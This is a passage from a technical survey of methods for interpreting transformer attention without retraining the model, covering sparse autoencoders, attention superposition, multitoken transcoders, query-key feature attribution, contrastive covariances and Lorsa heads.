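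The opposite worry is that interpretability research on attention speeds up capabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* presents its efficiency as a way to let models reason for longer and handle longer tasks, and a finding that most edges are unnecessary could help engineers make attention more efficient by removing them. So far the contribution is probably small, since DeepSeek reached million-token contexts with methods of its own and the gates of Draye and colleagues still require a softmax score for every token. That would change if someone learned to predict which gates will open using little compute, because the same predictor would shorten the list of edges a reader has to examine and reduce the compute needed to run the model.

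## Decomposing attention without changing the model

The methods so far train a new model or retrain an old one, so the circuits they yield are those of the resulting model. Other research aims to describe the attention layers without changing the model or its softmax, using only a few active parts for any given input.

### Autoencoders on attention outputs

A sparse autoencoder can rewrite an attention layer's output as a few active features. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for models with up to 2 billion parameters. If a feature reads the layer's output in the direction $r$, its activation before the bias and threshold is

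$$\sum_{m}\sum_{j \le i} A^{m}_{ij}\; r \cdot W_O^{m} v^{m}_j,$$

where $m$ numbers the heads. Each term belongs to one head and one token, so a researcher can rank the sources of an active feature.

Many of the features fell into three families: distant context, nearby context, and induction, which means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Kissane and colleagues also examined every head in the smallest GPT-2 and estimated that at least 90 percent have several unrelated roles. They then used the features to study why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. The features suggested that some of these heads look for a long matching stretch of text before copying and others for a short one, and further tests confirmed this.

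Such features describe the information that reaches a token, but not why the heads attended to the token it came from. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added them to attribution graphs in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic note that they ask readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. The features showed the layer and token where each step happened, but they helped less than the team expected because one could often guess them from the rest of the graph.

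### Several functions in one head, one function in several heads

Individual heads may be the wrong units to explain. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer performs more functions than it has heads, so each head contributes to several functions and shares each of them with other heads.

The toy experiment by Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), shows how this can work. It starts with five "true" features, each with its own sparse attention pattern $A^f$ and sparse OV matrix $W^f$. A model with only two heads has to reproduce their combined effect, followed by a ReLU. It learns two numbers for each feature, $m_f = (m_{1f}, m_{2f})$, which set the feature's share in each head, and it uses them to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying this out gives

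$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_f m_{kf}A^f\Big)\Big(\sum_g m_{kg}W^g\Big) = \sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\,A^f W^g,$$

where $A^f W^g$ stands for copying with $W^g$ along the edges of $A^f$. The terms with $f = g$ are the intended ones. The others copy the wrong content along an edge, and they can't all vanish, because at most two directions in a plane are at right angles to each other. If the five $m_f$ had length 1 and even spacing, the unwanted terms would have strengths of 0.31 and −0.81.

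Sparsity makes these errors tolerable. When a feature's OV matrix reads only a few channels, the wrong matrix often copies little, and the ReLU removes negative results. The trained model arranged its five features in a regular geometry, like the one in earlier toy models of superposition. The researchers tended not to see superposition with dense OV matrices.

Making each head's attention pattern sparse would not solve this, because the five patterns were already highly sparse. If each feature attends to one token in a hundred, each of the two heads has at most five open edges per row. But a head has only one OV circuit, so each of those edges carries a mixture of what several features copy.

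The edge penalty of Draye and colleagues should reduce how often heads share a function. A function shared by two heads needs two open edges, so training can lower the penalty by moving it into one head. The penalty doesn't address heads that perform several functions, because the additional functions add no penalty. Some sharing also remains in their sparse GPT-2, where several heads still share the step from "large" to "small".

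### A separate mixture of heads for each feature

If several heads share a function, a description can combine their patterns again. Jermyn and colleagues do this with a multitoken transcoder, a network that learns to predict an attention layer's output in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the vector of each token $j$ into sparse feature activations $z_{j,f}$.
2. Each feature moves between tokens along its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
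3. A decoder turns the activations that arrive at each token into the predicted output.

The activation of feature $f$ that arrives at token $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i}\Big(\lambda_{f0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_m \lambda_{fm}\,A^{m}_{ij}\Big)\, z_{j,f}.$$

The loadings $\lambda_{fm}$ are fixed for each feature. The term $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, which lets a feature stay at its current position.

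Because loadings can be negative, a mixture can be sparser than any of the patterns in it. Suppose two heads attend to three tokens with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A feature with loadings of 1 and −0.5 on these heads has the combined weights (0.5, 0, 0). Trained loadings will rarely cancel so exactly, but two diffuse heads can together contain a selective function that isn't visible in either pattern.

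The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many of the features had clean attention patterns. One attended to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features drew mostly on heads already known to perform induction, and features with similar loadings tended to have related meanings.

To test for superposition, the researchers limited each feature to a single head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and it linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. Superposition also seems to extend across layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. Both results are indirect evidence. They compare how many active features different networks need to describe the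 same values, but they don't identify a particular function that the model itself spreads over heads.

The mixtures also inherit the attention patterns from the original heads, so they leave open why a head attends where it does.

### Attributing a score to pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question. Earlier attribution graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, which could make the graphs nearly useless. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph showed an edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. It left out the interesting part, which is how the model chose that option.

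Their method starts from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. These write the vector of each token as a sum of active features with activations $f_a$ and directions $d_a$, plus a bias and an error. A score is a product of two such vectors, so it splits into pairs:

$$\sqrt{d_k}\; s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_b + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

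Each term shows how much one feature of the current token and one feature of the earlier token together add to the score. The sum is exact for the plain attention described here, though some position encodings complicate it. With 50 active features per token, one score has 2,500 terms and one row over 256 tokens has 640,000, so researchers look only at the largest.

A large contribution to a score doesn't guarantee a large effect on attention, because the weights stay the same if every other score in the row rises by the same amount. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores but not the competition between tokens. They can see negative contributions at other tokens but have to look for the important ones by hand.

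The next step is to find which heads matter for an edge in the graph. A feature can influence another feature several layers later through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow about 39 million chains (33⁵), even before counting intermediate tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an autoencoder at every layer, so each edge spans only one layer and splits into one term per head. However, the steps through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and the resulting attributions may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

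#### What the attributions revealed

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attributions suggest that this happens in two stages. First, some heads attend from "Sally" to the title before it and record that the previous token was "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers tested the second stage by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where the relevant heads compute their attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names.

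In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to an option that carries a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer. The researchers could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5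 = 23. The OV circuit alone would not have revealed this mechanism, because much the same "banana" features feed both answers, and the answer depends on which heads attend to "banana".

These interventions are the best evidence for the method because they change the original model rather than a simplified copy, but they cover only a few chosen prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced single features into an attention score. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* splits scores in the same way for the few edges left in its retrained model.

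#### How many dimensions a match needs

Ideally, an attention score would come from a few matches, each between one query direction and one key direction. Jermyn and colleagues looked for these matches by training paired query and key features to reproduce a head's attention pattern. They struggled to reproduce it closely with few active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that single directions are too simple a unit.

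One example from Kamath and colleagues also supports this. When "Aunt Mary" appears again after "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads match "Mary" with "the token after Mary". They also match one aunt-or-uncle feature with another, and the two pairs interact little.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for whole subspaces and need no autoencoder. For a chosen attribute, they collect queries $q$ together with keys $k^+$ that match the query on this attribute and keys $k^-$ that don't, while everything else about the two keys stays the same. They then compute

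$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big].$$

Anything unrelated to the attribute cancels in $\Delta C$. The number of large singular values is the number of dimensions the head uses for the match, and the singular vectors give the directions of those dimensions in query and key space.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on small heads that had to find one of 16 items by two hidden attributes. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as both attributes fitted into the head. Swapping the relevant parts of two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the attributes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them together and the method no longer separated them. They also found interpretable subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, including some for the category of an item in a list. But a person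 has to name the attribute first, so the method can't discover a match nobody thought of.

### Replacing the layer with thousands of small heads

Jermyn and colleagues first tried training a wide attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate the original one. This produced some interpretable heads, but the researchers could not get the training to work well. Lorsa, a similar design from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), was more successful.

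Each Lorsa head has a single value channel. The head's activation at token $i$ is $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$, and it writes this number to the residual stream in one fixed direction. Only the heads with the largest activations at each token contribute to the output, and training minimises the difference between their sum and the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
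| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 and 18 million | 64 and 512 million |

Here "sparse" means that few heads are active. The attention edges are still dense, but they are easier to read than those of an ordinary head because each token contributes a single number, $A_{ij} v_j$, as in Gao and colleagues' string-closing head.

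Lorsa recovered familiar functions such as induction and attention sinks, often in narrower versions. One learned head performs induction only for the word "you" and corresponds about equally to two original heads. Roughly a quarter of the learned heads are spread over several original heads, which supports the superposition hypothesis, but most correspond mainly to one.

When Llama is given a prompt like "36+62=", three heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

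In Pythia, automated explanations worked about as well for Lorsa heads as for autoencoder features. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

Lorsa mainly simplifies the OV side. Giving each head fewer query and key dimensions made the imitation considerably worse, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and let 64 or 128 heads share each set. Because of this sharing, they don't consider the heads fully independent. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive. In the software package *Llamascopium*, the same research group, OpenMOSS, links a similar problem in autoencoders to attention outputs that occupy only a small part of the available space.

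In February 2026, the group combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP blocks into what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws such graphs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3. Selecting a Lorsa head shows which pairs of query and key features contributed most to its attention, so one graph shows both what a head moves and why it attends where it does.

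### Incomplete descriptions and dense mixtures

None of these methods changes the model, so they don't reduce its capability, and they work on models that people already use. However, their descriptions of the model are incomplete. He et al. found that Lorsa and autoencoders make correlated errors on the same layers and tokens, so both may miss some of what attention computes.

A graph may not show how much of the model's computation it leaves out. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a replacement model built from cross-layer transcoders can match the original exactly on a given prompt, but only with frozen attention patterns and added error corrections. When transcoder outputs fully replace the original values, the most likely next token matches the original model's on only about 50 percent of prompts, even with the original attention layers. Replacing those layers too would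 probably add more errors.

Gao and colleagues argue that circuits built from learned features are simple because they abstract away computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model. They also object that mixtures over heads are usually too dense to give simple circuits. Work from earlier in 2025 only partly answers the second objection. Induction features draw mainly on a few known heads, and most Lorsa heads correspond to a single original head. But Jermyn and colleagues don't report how many heads a typical feature needs, and their description became clearly worse when they limited each feature to one head.

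In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to remove one behaviour. Fewer than half as many were enough once they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, so they suspect that some of these heads contribute only when others stop attending. The density of a mixture may therefore depend on whether one counts only the heads that normally carry a feature or also those that can replace them.
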